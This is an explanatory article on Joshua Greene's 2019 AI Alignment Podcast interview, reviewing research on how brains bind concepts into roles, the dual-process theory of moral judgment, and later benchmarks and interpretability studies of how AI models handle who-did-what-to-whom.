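# Joshua Greene on the AI Alignment Podcast (2019): How People Combine Concepts and Make Moral Choices

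## What was the conversation about, and what does a listener need to know first?

*Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene* is a 21 February 2019 episode of the AI Alignment Podcast, a Future of Life Institute series on how to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The host, Lucas Perry, interviews Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychology professor who studies moral judgment and decision making and wrote the book *Moral Tribes*. They recorded the interview in Puerto Rico at Beneficial AGI 2019, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the broad range of cognitive abilities that humans have. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes itself as a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, including AI.

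Perry thought a moral psychologist belonged on the series because humans are the only known general intelligence, so studying how they think can reveal the principles of intelligence and help researchers build AGI that benefits people. Perry also expected the research to inform group decisions and policy. In another Future of Life Institute episode, Greene and Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab discussed how to teach machines to be moral when people disagree about what is moral. The 2019 conversation hardly touches that question, and neither speaker proposes a method for giving an AI system human values.

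Greene's own reason was that understanding human thought is "really quite parallel" to building AGI. He hoped the two fields would learn from each other. Researchers could train an artificial neural network on a task that people do well, examine how the network does it, and then look for the same process in the brain. They could also try out structures found in the brain in a network. Apart from the brain's complexity, Greene pointed out another obstacle. Neuroscientists learn a great deal from invasive experiments on rats and monkeys, but only humans have the general intelligence that AI researchers want to copy, and it would be unethical to do such experiments on them.

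### Two lines of research

Greene divided the lab's work into individual and collective intelligence, and the conversation follows that division. The main claim about individual intelligence is that the brain forms a thought by putting concepts into reusable roles, such as the one who acts and the one acted upon, somewhat as a computer program assigns values to variables. The main claim about collective intelligence is that people more often choose what does the most good overall when they first ask themselves what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be.

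Greene's technical name for the topic of the first half is "multimodal compositional semantics". Semantics is the study of meaning, and "multimodal" means that a thought can involve words, images and other forms of representation. "Compositional" means that the meaning of a thought or sentence depends on its parts and how they combine. Greene's example was "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The two sentences describe different events, but a mind that registered only the concepts *dog*, *cat* and *chasing* could not tell them apart. A reader has to work out who did what to whom, and word order alone is not enough, because "the cat was chased by the dog" puts the cat first even though the dog is still the pursuer.

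This ability lets people understand things they have never encountered. Someone who knows the names of twenty animals and ten verbs for what one animal can do to another can understand 20 × 19 × 10 = 3,800 different sentences built from them, without being taught each one. Greene's own example was a giraffe chasing a Komodo dragon. Few people have seen a picture of that, but anyone who knows what the two animals look like would recognize it at once.

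Greene also wanted to explain the ability to hold an idea in mind without believing it. If Greene tells you about playing basketball with LeBron James yesterday and then admits to making it up, you still have the idea, but you now represent it as false. Greene suggested that most animals get their ideas through perception and believe them by default, whereas humans can treat an idea as true, false or undecided. Planning depends on this ability because it requires imagining situations that do not exist yet.

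### Why a thought is neither a picture nor a string of words

Greene argued against the old idea that thinking is a kind of picturing, using the sentence "Yesterday my uncle fired his lawyer." Greene believed the example came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. You might imagine a man in a suit pointing sternly at another man in a suit, but the lawyer could be a woman, and the uncle could have done the firing by phone while floating in a swimming pool. These scenes all fit the sentence but look nothing alike, so its meaning cannot be the picture you happened to form. The example works well against the idea that a meaning is a particular mental image, but it leaves open whether images help people understand.

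The opposite answer is that thinking consists of moving symbols around, as in a language. This runs into the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning if only other symbols define them. For example, you could look up word after word in a dictionary written in a language you don't know and never learn what any of them refers to. Greene imagined building an intelligent system in roughly this way, by giving it a huge number of true sentences about the world and rules for inferring more. He did not think it would work. He said you do not really understand the word "apple" unless you have some sense of how an apple looks, feels or tastes.

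Greene immediately qualified the apple example. A person can know what an apple is without having eaten one, and can even learn about an unfamiliar fruit from a description alone, given experience with other fruits or other physical objects. Greene claimed that some words have to connect with perception and action, and that the rest can build on them. Greene called this grounded cognition, meaning thought whose representations derive, at least at first, from perception and physical interaction.

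Greene's support for this view was informal. Elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees show signs of sophisticated thinking without anything like human language, so it is unlikely that all thought consists of manipulating linguistic symbols. Children always understand physical objects before they understand democratic politics. Both observations fit grounded cognition. Greene thought that builders of AGI would also have to start with physical objects, but evidence about how animals and children develop does not show that a very different kind of system, with a different history, must develop the same way.

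Greene placed thought somewhere between images and words but did not claim to know what it is. It might be only a mechanism for translating between the two, or there might be a deeper "language of thought". Greene took that phrase from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner system of symbols with its own grammar, distinct from any spoken language.

### The theory behind "gut reactions"

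In the second half of the interview, Greene said that people will face policy questions on which their "gut reactions" may go against the greater good. Listeners who know Greene's earlier work will recognize the dual-process theory of moral judgment in that phrase. Neither Greene nor Perry names the theory in the episode, but it is what Greene is best known for among moral psychologists. It holds that moral judgments come from fast, automatic emotional responses and from slower, controlled reasoning, and that the two can conflict. Greene linked the emotional responses with deontological judgments, which treat certain acts as wrong even when they would bring about more good, and controlled reasoning with utilitarian judgments, which favor the choice with the best overall consequences.

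The theory grew out of two imaginary cases that philosophers had long argued over. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should turn it. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say you should not, though the numbers are the same. Most people also approve of turning the trolley when the side track loops back toward the five and only the body of the one person on it stops the trolley. Turning it then uses that person as a mere means, so Immanuel Kant's objection to using people that way doesn't fully explain why most people reject pushing the stranger.

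Greene et al. (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, set the philosophical question aside and asked what produces the different answers. They hypothesized that the thought of pushing someone to their death stirs emotion in a way that the thought of hitting a switch does not. To test this, they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates read 60 short dilemmas in the scanner and judged the action in each one "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

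The dilemmas came in three kinds:

- "Personal" moral dilemmas resembled the footbridge case. The action would seriously injure a particular person or group, and it would do so without merely deflecting a threat that already existed. One example was taking a person's organs to give to five others.
- "Impersonal" moral dilemmas were all the rest of the moral ones, such as the switch case or keeping the money from a lost wallet.
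- Non-moral dilemmas were everyday choices, such as whether to travel by bus or by train.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in three areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. They produced less activity in areas associated with working memory, though one of those differences did not recur in the second experiment. In that experiment, which also measured response times, people who judged a personal harm "appropriate" took longer to answer than people who judged it "inappropriate", and there was no such gap for the other dilemmas. Greene et al. had predicted this delay because they reasoned that anyone who approves of pushing the stranger must first overcome an emotional response against it. They called their conclusion descriptive, meaning that they had not shown any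 judgment to be right or wrong.

Eighteen people are a small sample for a theory of moral judgment, and the inference from brain activity to emotion is also less secure than it looked in 2001. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out that researchers now assign several of the "emotional" areas to the default mode network, whose function is still disputed and which later work has linked to the level of detail people hold in mind. They add that the scans distinguished between kinds of dilemma but not between people who approved and people who disapproved. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues partly addressed this in 2004 in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, which compared answers within difficult personal dilemmas. Utilitarian judgments went with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated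 with cognitive control.

The most damaging objection concerned the response times. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues reanalyzed the 2001 data in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (2009) and found that the delay came from the choice of dilemmas. Several of the personal dilemmas described a harm with no good utilitarian reason for it. People rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers and made approvals look slow by comparison. In the dilemmas with a real conflict, such as the footbridge case, approving took no longer than disapproving.

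In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted the result, called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work", and agreed that the response times from 2001 did not support the theory. But Greene argued that better evidence had since appeared. In a 2008 experiment, Greene's group had people judge high-conflict dilemmas while doing a second, distracting task. The distraction slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones, as one would expect if only the utilitarian judgments draw on controlled reasoning. Greene also cited a 2007 study of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an injury that blunts emotion. These patients made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as the comparison group.

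The reply was reasonable, but other evidence counted against the claim about speed. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) also gave people dilemmas along with a demanding second task. Even under that load, people who chose the deontological answer were less confident and found the decision harder when saving more lives required the opposite choice. They seemed to be drawn to the utilitarian answer without having to reason their way to it. By *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepted that such dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still maintained, mostly because of studies of brain-damaged patients, that an emotional response and a rational response compete and come from distinct processes.

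The broadest test so far gives the original idea modest support. In *Intuitive deontology?*, Rahal, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues (2025) pooled 731 effects from 139 studies of intuition and deliberation in moral dilemmas. Intuition favored deontological judgments, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). At that ratio, if half of the people who deliberate give the deontological answer, about 54% of those who answer intuitively would too. The difference is probably real, but it is far too small to explain why most people would turn the trolley but most would refuse to push the stranger.

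Quinlan and Cohen go further and call the theory unfalsifiable. They argue that researchers label an answer "utilitarian" because it saves more lives, then treat the label as proof that the person reasoned in a utilitarian way. If a group splits evenly over a dilemma, half may have weighed consequences while half followed a rule, or everyone may have answered at random. The complaint about labels is fair, and it applies to much of the research on trolley cases. But "unfalsifiable" seems too strong, since Greene has already abandoned one part of the theory because of evidence from response times. His remark about gut reactions depends on only a small part of the theory, the claim that people sometimes feel a strong resistance to the choice that would do more good, whether or not that feeling arrives first.

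## How does the brain combine concepts into a thought?

Greene hypothesizes that the brain uses separate areas to represent the separate roles in a thought. One small patch of the left temporal lobe represents the agent, the one who does something, and a patch beside it represents the patient, the one it is done to. When you read "the dog chased the cat", activity in the agent patch stands for *dog* and activity in the patient patch stands for *cat*. When you read "the cat chased the dog", the same two patches swap contents. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Greene compared them to data registers, the small stores in a computer's processor that hold whatever value a program puts there.

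Greene explained the advantage with two ways of converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. One is a table with a Fahrenheit value beside every Celsius value. From −40 to 100 degrees, in steps of a tenth of a degree, the table would need 1,401 entries, and it still could not convert 100.1. The other is a formula, F = 1.8C + 32, which works for any temperature because C is a variable. Greene's point was that "something does something to something else" is also a recurring structure, so a brain that already has it only needs to fill it in. To add a Komodo dragon to the twenty animals and ten verbs from the previous section, a brain with slots would only have to learn what a Komodo dragon is. A table of sentence meanings would need 400 new entries, 200 for what the dragon could do to the other animals and 200 for what they could do to it.

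That is an argument about good design, and brains need not be well designed.

### The 2015 experiments

Steven Frankland ("Steven Franklin" in the transcript), then a doctoral student at Harvard, led the experiments behind the claim. He and Greene published them in 2015 as *An Architecture for Encoding Sentence Meaning in Left Mid-Superior Temporal Cortex*. They used decoding, which means training a classifier to infer from a pattern of brain activity what a person is reading, seeing or thinking about. Older fMRI studies mostly looked for regions that became more active during a task. That would not have helped here, because a sentence and its reversal contain the same words and take about the same effort to read. A classifier can detect finer differences in the pattern within a region.

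In the first experiment, people read sentences and their reversals in both the active and the passive voice. The classifier had to group "the dog chased the cat" with "the cat was chased by the dog", and separate both from sentences in which the cat chased the dog. Without the passives, it could have succeeded by tracking which animal was named first. Using activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex (lmSTC), it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers almost never confuse who chased whom, so if this is the right region, most of the classifier's errors must come from crude measurement.

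A region on the right side of the brain did about as well. Frankland and Greene preferred lmSTC because of its relation to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional responses. The amygdala responded more to a grandfather kicking a baby than to a baby kicking a grandfather. Frankland reported in *Man Bites Dog* (2015), a dissertation on the same research, that patterns in lmSTC predicted that response. Other parts of the brain may therefore use the information in lmSTC, although a correlation cannot show that one region sends information to the other.

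The second experiment tested whether lmSTC has separate areas for the agent and the patient. Twenty-five people read sentences made from four nouns (man, girl, dog, cat) and five verbs (chased, scratched, bumped, approached, blocked). The agent and patient were always different, which left 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 propositions, and each person saw every proposition six times. The classifier had to identify which of the four nouns was the agent, or which was the patient.

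Frankland and Greene trained the classifier on sentences with four of the verbs and tested it on the fifth. If they had trained and tested it on "chased" alone, it might have learned only the pattern for a chasing dog. To identify the dog in "the dog bumped the man" without training on "bumped", it needed a pattern for *dog as agent* that stayed the same whatever the dog was doing. They found two adjacent areas, which are the "registers". One carried information about the agent but not detectably about the patient, and the other carried information about the patient but not detectably about the agent.

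The linguistics blog post *brains grammars and hype part 2* (2015) accepted that the paper may have found a region that tracks roles, but called its claim to explain how the brain codes them "quite overblown". That criticism is fair, because a computer writes values into a register and reads them out again, while decoding *dog* from a patch of cortex shows only that information about the dog is present there. It doesn't show how the information got there or what the brain does with it.

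### How much better than chance?

Greene told Perry that one can decode the agent "better than chance". Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) report in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* that the effect in Frankland and Greene's second experiment was at most about one percentage point in either area. Guessing among four nouns gives 90 correct answers in 360 trials (25%), and one extra percentage point brings that to about 94. Effects this small are normal in fMRI because the data are very noisy, so the size alone is no reason to dismiss the finding. But it makes a failure to decode something hard to interpret. If the patient can't be decoded from the agent area, the information might be absent, or the signal might be too weak to detect.

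Lalisse and Smolensky reanalyzed the data, which Frankland had shared with them, to distinguish these possibilities. They assumed that the brain's pattern for a sentence is the sum of a pattern for dog-as-agent and a pattern for cat-as-patient. If the brain uses registers, the two patterns occupy different voxels, the small cubes of tissue that the scanner measures. If it uses a distributed code, they spread across the same voxels. The brain could still tell the two sentences apart, because dog-as-agent and dog-as-patient have different patterns, so the sums differ.

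They then compared two ways of predicting the activity in each area. One used a single role and ignored the other. The other used both, so that when the model had to guess the agent it already knew the patient, and vice versa. If the agent area carried no information about patients, then including the patient should not have improved anything there. These were the accuracies:

| | Agent, one role modeled | Agent, both roles modeled | Patient, one role modeled | Patient, both roles modeled |
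|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent area | 25.6% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| Patient area | 25.9% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 27.3% |

Modeling both roles raised accuracy in every comparison, and the gains for patients were statistically significant in both areas. Lalisse and Smolensky concluded that the codes for the two roles overlap in a way "quite unlike the data registers of a computer".

Their evidence also has weaknesses. The analysis was exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. They used a different decoding method from the original paper, and when they modeled one role, they could not reproduce its finding that the agent can be decoded from the agent area. The two areas they defined shared some voxels. A single voxel contains tens of thousands of neurons, so agents and patients could have separate neurons and still share voxels.

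The 25% baseline is questionable too. When the model had information that the dog was the patient, the dog was still one of its four candidates for the agent, although nobody had read "the dog chased the dog". A model that chose this impossible answer 22% of the time instead of 25% would score 26% without any information about the agent.

Lalisse and Smolensky also tried using the patterns for patients to identify agents, which should fail if the patterns are specific to roles. Across the two areas together, accuracy was slightly above chance, at 25.9%. The model may therefore have partly detected *dog* regardless of whether the dog was the agent or the patient. The original finding and the reanalysis both depend on differences of about one percentage point, and these data are too noisy to show whether the brain uses registers or an overlapping code.

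### Woman as agent, woman as chaser

*Two Ways to Build a Thought* (Frankland and Greene, 2020) reports a larger experiment on how general the roles are, rather than where they are. It distinguishes broad roles from narrow ones. A broad role such as *woman as agent* is the same whether the woman is chasing or climbing, while a narrow role such as *woman as chaser* applies only to chasing. Broad roles make it easy to handle new combinations, but they leave out what the event is like. Picturing a woman chasing something requires combining the woman with the chasing, since a chasing woman looks different from a climbing one.

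They analyzed scans of 48 people, who each read 240 different sentences once. The sentences combined six animals (such as a moose, a hawk and a goose) with eight verbs, and none of them had turned up in a Google search. This time they predicted brain activity from the sentences. For each voxel, they used 200 sentences to fit a model of how activity depended on the parts of a sentence, then used the model to predict activity for the other 40.

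Narrow roles, but not broad ones, predicted activity in an area of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The reverse was true in lmSTC. In part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, activity was *less* alike for sentences that shared a combination such as "the moose surprised" than for sentences that did not. Frankland and Greene suggested that the hippocampus separates similar events so that people don't mix them up later. They called the hippocampal effect "somewhat weak" and said it might come from showing people so many similar sentences in a row.

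The experiment also tested whether the "agent" area reported in 2015 was tracking grammar, since the agent in an active sentence with a verb like "chased" is always the grammatical subject. Some of the new verbs separated the two. The hawk is the subject of both "the hawk noticed the moose" and "the hawk surprised the moose", but the hawk's mental state changes in the first and the moose's in the second. A model that grouped animals by their role in the event predicted activity in lmSTC, while a model that grouped them by grammar did not. But the direct comparison between the two models was not significant (P = 0.14), so the result favors meaning over grammar without establishing it.

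The results for the register hypothesis were mixed. A search within lmSTC found a significant cluster for broad roles, but the effect was only a trend (P = 0.078) when Frankland and Greene tested each person using a cluster located from everyone else's data. Agent and patient information appeared in the same relative positions as before. Frankland's dissertation had also reported a replication of that layout, and the 2015 paper included one that used part of these 48 people's data. But the new analysis found no significant difference between what the two areas represented (P = 0.71), and Frankland and Greene wrote that they had no evidence here for "role-selective regions". They did not know why the two kinds of analysis gave different results. The case for reusable roles therefore does not depend on separate locations, and the evidence for those locations is the weaker part of Greene's 2019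 account.

In two fMRI studies reported in a 2019 preprint, Frankland and Greene found that part of the left middle temporal gyrus, just below lmSTC, combined verbs with patients but not with agents. This further complicates the comparison with computers, because a computer storing *chased(dog, cat)* has no reason to treat the dog and the cat differently. Human languages do seem to treat agents and patients differently. For example, the meaning of "throw" changes between throwing a ball and throwing a party, but it depends little on who does the throwing.

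### Where else composition happens

Later studies found that more of the brain is involved. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* (2024) examined speaking rather than reading and found sentence meaning encoded across a large network on the left side of the brain. Within the language areas, roles tied to a specific event were encoded in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region low in the frontal lobe that includes much of Broca's area. *Compositionality in the semantic network* (2025) pooled scans of 85 people who had read two-word combinations. It identified the same gyrus, along with a cluster in the left middle superior temporal sulcus, close to the region Frankland and Greene identified.

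The rule that best described how those two-word meanings combined was symmetric, meaning that it treated both words alike. A symmetric rule can give a rough meaning for "party boat", but on its own it cannot distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog. "Composition" probably covers several operations in different parts of the brain. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* (2025) reports that the regions involved when people built new meanings from an abstract rule also help control many other kinds of thinking.

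The best recent support for separate locations came from electrodes placed directly on the brain during neurosurgical treatment. In 2019 Greene regretted that researchers had made little progress in combining fMRI, which shows where brain activity occurs, with EEG, which records from the scalp and shows when. Electrodes on the brain's surface show both. In *Decoding words during sentence production* (2025), ten patients named six characters and then described scenes in which one acted on another. In the motor areas that control speech, the words became active in the order the patients said them. In the frontal lobe, subjects were encoded in the inferior frontal gyrus and objects in the middle frontal gyrus. This is a code by location, as Greene proposed, but it is in a different lobe and concerns grammatical roles in speech, which can differ from who acted on whom. For example, Frankenstein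 is the subject of "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula", although Dracula does the hitting.

Studies of brain damage can show whether people need a region, not only whether it is active. Frankland and Greene cited an earlier study in which damage to lmSTC made people worse at working out who did what to whom. *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* (2025) tested 33 people who had lost some language ability after a stroke by having them match spoken sentences to pictures. Errors about who did what were associated with damage to several left temporal and parietal areas. After the analysis controlled for how well people could hold sounds in short-term memory, the errors were no longer associated with damage to the middle and front parts of the superior temporal gyrus, but were still associated with damage farther back. Frankland and Greene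 place their registers roughly in those middle and front parts, where damage may cause mistakes partly because people forget what they have heard.

### Do pictures have to become words?

Greene described an experiment, still under way, that graduate student Dillon Plunkett was leading with Frankland. People saw two photographs, two sentences, or one of each, and decided whether the two meant the same thing. The photographs showed male and female chefs, children and prisoners chasing or pushing one another. The sentences used pairs of synonyms, so that "the chef chased the kid" matched "the child was pursued by the cook". Greene wanted to know whether translating between a picture and a sentence involves some distinctive process, and whether people who compare two pictures first put them into words. If they do, language areas of the brain should become active even when no words are on the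 screen.

The experiment does not seem to have led to a published paper. A December 2025 version of Greene's *Publications* page lists nothing that matches it, but the list is incomplete, so a paper could still exist.

Another group answered a large part of the question in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021). In an fMRI experiment, people judged whether events in sentences and drawings were plausible. Language areas responded more during these judgments than during a purely visual task, even for the drawings. Taken alone, this result would suggest that people do put pictures into words.

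The study then tested two people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension caused by extensive damage to the brain's language areas. They did very badly at matching sentences to pictures, but they judged whether drawings of one character acting on another were plausible almost as well as people without brain damage. Two such cases are enough to refute the claim that everyone needs language to work out who is doing what to whom. The result fits Greene's view that a thought is not a string of words, and it shows why activity in a brain region is weak evidence that a task depends on that region. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, arguing that if people do reason in an inner language, it is not a natural language such as English.

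### Thinking of something without believing it

Greene's story about playing basketball with LeBron James raised a different question, how the brain distinguishes believing a thought from merely having it. *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2023 paper from the lab by Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues, compared two theories named after Descartes and Spinoza. In the Cartesian theory, people understand an idea and assess it before they believe or reject it. In the Spinozan theory, people believe an idea as soon as they understand it, and need an extra step to stop believing it. If the Spinozan theory is right, you briefly believed in the basketball game even if you doubted it a moment later.

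To test this, Bernhard and colleagues had 70 people play a version of the shell game, in which an object is hidden in one of several places. Depending on the setup, people believed that the object, say a dog, was in the upper right corner, wanted it to be there because they would win money, or only thought of it there. The right inferior frontal gyrus was more active when people thought of the object in a location without believing it was there, whether or not they wanted it to be. The researchers took this as support for the Spinozan theory, because withholding belief seemed to take extra work.

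On the Spinozan account, humans believe their ideas by default, as Greene said most animals do, but can override that default. The evidence is suggestive, but the extra activity could have another cause. Someone who thinks of the dog in one corner without believing it is there may also have to keep the other possible locations in mind, which takes effort under either theory.

The card example came from related research. Greene said the lab could decode *dog* from part of the brain's motivational circuitry when people would win five dollars if a dog turned up under a card, but not when they only thought about a dog. He took this to mean the brain represents the same idea in different places depending on what the person is using it for. The 2023 paper used rewards in a similar way, but its main finding is about belief. Greene's publication list has no separate paper on the card result.

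## Can AI systems now do what Greene said they could not?

In 2019, machine learning was good at recognizing objects and labeling familiar scenes, such as a dog chasing a cat. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Greene gave an example of a picture he thought it could not describe: Winston Churchill in a rowboat with a goat and a dog, all three on roller skates, on a purple ocean. People can describe this at a glance, although nobody has seen anything like it. Greene said the algorithms of the time generalized poorly and relied on "brute statistical associations", which would not be enough for a scene this strange.

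Greene also guessed that the neural network models of 2019 did not capture well how people combine concepts. He agreed with the view, which he credited mainly to the AI company DeepMind, that AGI has to start from grounded cognition rather than from sentences and rules of inference.

Greene proposed a way to test generalization. A network first learns to recognize a giraffe chasing a lion and a lion chasing a giraffe, then learns what a Komodo dragon looks like. It should recognize a giraffe chasing a Komodo dragon the first time it sees one if it has learned chasing as a relation with two open places, but fail if it has only learned what certain chases look like. Greene also said that a system must at least recognize the scene in an image and put it into words before one can say it "really knows" what it is looking at. Perry added that it must generalize to new cases, and Greene agreed that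 this was key.

The best AI systems of 2026 usually meet that minimum, but their remaining mistakes often look like the ones Greene described. Meeting the minimum also does not show that they combine concepts the way people do.

### Recognizing who does what to whom

For several years the evidence supported Greene. Winoground, a benchmark from 2022, gave vision-language models (networks that take both pictures and text) two pictures and two captions that used the same words in different orders. To pass an item, a model had to rate both correct pairings above both wrong ones. A model that rated the four pairings at random would pass one item in six, and *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports that every model in the original study scored about at chance. In a 2023 benchmark, a model named BLIP chose "the grass is eating the horse"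 over the correct caption, with 81% confidence. A model that ignores word order would be expected to make this kind of mistake. By 2026 an open model could pass 66% of Winoground with the aid of a program that parsed each caption into a graph of who did what.

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tests separately whether a model can tell who is acting in a picture, who is acting in a sentence, and whether the sentence describes the picture correctly. Each of the 192 pictures shows a man in red and a man in blue, one doing something to the other, such as chasing, feeding or pushing him. The sentences are in six languages, and half of them mention the man being acted on first, as in "Blue is pushed by red", so a model cannot succeed by assuming that the first man mentioned is the one acting.

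Qwen3-VL-32B, a model anyone can download, identified the agent in 99.5% of the pictures and in every patient-first sentence, and it was nearly perfect at comparing the two. With patient-first Japanese sentences, the smaller InternVL3.5-8B identified the agent in 99.4% of the pictures and 100% of the sentences, but it was right only 54.5% of the time about whether they matched. At least part of this failure came from a bias toward answering "yes" rather than an inability to combine the two facts. The model accepted 90.3% of the mismatched sentences along with nearly all the matching ones, and when Abtahi and Maksud raised the threshold for a "yes", its accuracy rose to 87.8%.

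They left chasing out of that comparison because InternVL3.5-8B got only one of the 16 chasing pictures right. It isn't always clear from a still picture who is chasing whom, which is a drawback of Greene's favorite example. The larger InternVL3.5-38B got all 16 right.

Either man in a colored shirt is as likely to push the other, so these pictures do not show what happens when a scene contradicts expectations, as the rowboat example does. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 generated pictures of reversed events, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. People and models chose between a sentence describing the picture and one describing the usual event, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

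| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 94.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% |
| Small open models that reason before answering | 54.5–68.3% |
| Small open models that answer at once | 32.8–47.5% |

The models in the last row did worse than guessing. They tended to pick the tiger chasing the rabbit, whatever the picture showed, because that is what usually happens. This is very close to what Greene meant by brute statistical associations. The leading commercial models mostly avoided this error. Their makers have released stronger models since, so the 5.5-point gap between people and the best model may have narrowed.

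Even the small models often picked up more from the pictures than their answers showed. Ling and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B describe each picture freely, then had commercial models answer the question from that description alone. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 76.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B often included the reversal in its description but still chose the familiar sentence when it had to pick one.

AI's work in mathematics is a stronger reason to think Greene's phrase no longer fits the best models. "Every number has a larger number" is true and "some number is larger than every number" is false, though the two sentences combine the same concepts. A long proof contains many statements like these, and mixing up the roles in just one can invalidate the proof. By late 2026, AI systems could handle such statements reliably enough to prove theorems that had long gone unproven.

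### Drawing a mouse that chases a cat

Greene wanted to understand the "cognitive engine" that both interprets and generates new combinations, and AI systems have had more trouble generating them than interpreting them. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) found that DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 images but did far worse when asked for a cat chasing a dog. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same bias toward familiar combinations for ten actions. For example, models asked for a mouse chasing a cat tended to draw a cat chasing a mouse.

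Word order misleads image generators too. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture of two animals, such as a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and told them what each animal should do. When the instruction mentioned the left animal first, Google's Nano Banana assigned the actions correctly 96.3% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-Image 94.4%. When it mentioned the right animal first, these figures fell to 91.9% and 79.6%. The instruction meant the same thing in either order, so the drop shows that the models were partly relying on order. The true error rates are probably higher, because Zhang and colleagues did not score pictures in which the animals or actions were unclear.

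The closest test to the Komodo dragon one is *MIBE* (2026), a benchmark in which image generators receive reference pictures of particular figures and must draw a scene where they interact. GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5 did worst on the interaction, which is the step Greene cared about. The other four generators did worst on the figures' appearance, though one of them, Nano Banana, also had trouble with interactions. It sometimes drew the same figure twice to show it doing two things at once, and sometimes left out an action.

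A newer model, GPT-Image-2, can do better. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tested it on a still life with eight relations, including a bottle behind a book, a phone leaning against the bottle and an eraser inside a bowl. *GenOlympiad* marked its picture correct, while Seedream failed. This is as complicated as the rowboat, but it's a single prompt, and the marking must have been lenient, because the prompt specifies "exactly eight objects" and then names ten, which no picture could completely satisfy.

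None of this is quite the test Greene proposed. A commercial model's training data almost certainly includes plenty of Komodo dragons, and perhaps pictures of them chasing things. Researchers can know that a combination is new to a network only if they control everything it learns from, which in practice means training a small one themselves.

### How one network binds values to variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They gave it short programs made of lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asked for the value of one letter. To find z, the network has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8. Each program had 16 such lines, most of them irrelevant, and the chains were up to four steps long. The network had no built-in way to store a variable. Training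 on 450,000 programs only adjusted its connections to make the right answer more likely.

Its accuracy rose in two jumps. At first it learned only that the answer must be a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Then it reached 56% by answering with the number on the first or second line of the program, a shortcut that often worked because long chains tended to start there. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs passed 99.9%.

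To find out how it did this, Wu and colleagues ran the same program twice, once with b = 8 and once with another number in place of the 8. They then copied the network's internal activity at one point from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to the new number, that point must have been carrying the value of b. Repeating this at many points let them trace the route the number took. For each word or symbol in the program, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, here 512 of them, which it updates layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from one symbol's list to another's. In the example, the process goes roughly like this:

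1. In layers 6 and 7, attention heads copy the 8 from "b = 8" to the b at the end of "q = b".
2. In layers 7 and 8, they copy it from there to the q at the end of "z = q".
3. By layer 10, it has reached the z in the question.
4. In layer 11, the last, it moves to the position where the network gives its answer.

One of the heads took part in both the second and third steps of longer chains, so the network reused some of its machinery rather than learning each step separately. The network also kept names and values apart. Wu and colleagues found one set of patterns in the lists that represented which letter a line was about, and another for which number it held. Swapping only the number patterns changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter patterns did so 87% of the time.

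This resembles Greene's slots in the most important way, because the network can assign any digit to any letter and retrieve it without needing a table of every possible program. The evidence is also stronger than the decoding results for the brain, because Wu and colleagues changed the stored value and saw the answer change with it.

But the network has no fixed place for each variable, whereas Greene's hypothesis assigns one patch of cortex to the agent and another to the patient. The network stores a value wherever the relevant symbol appears in the program. Names and values are patterns spread over the same 512 numbers, which is closer to the overlapping code that Lalisse and Smolensky proposed for the brain. A letter in a program is also a temporary label, unlike *agent*, which is a role that applies to countless events.

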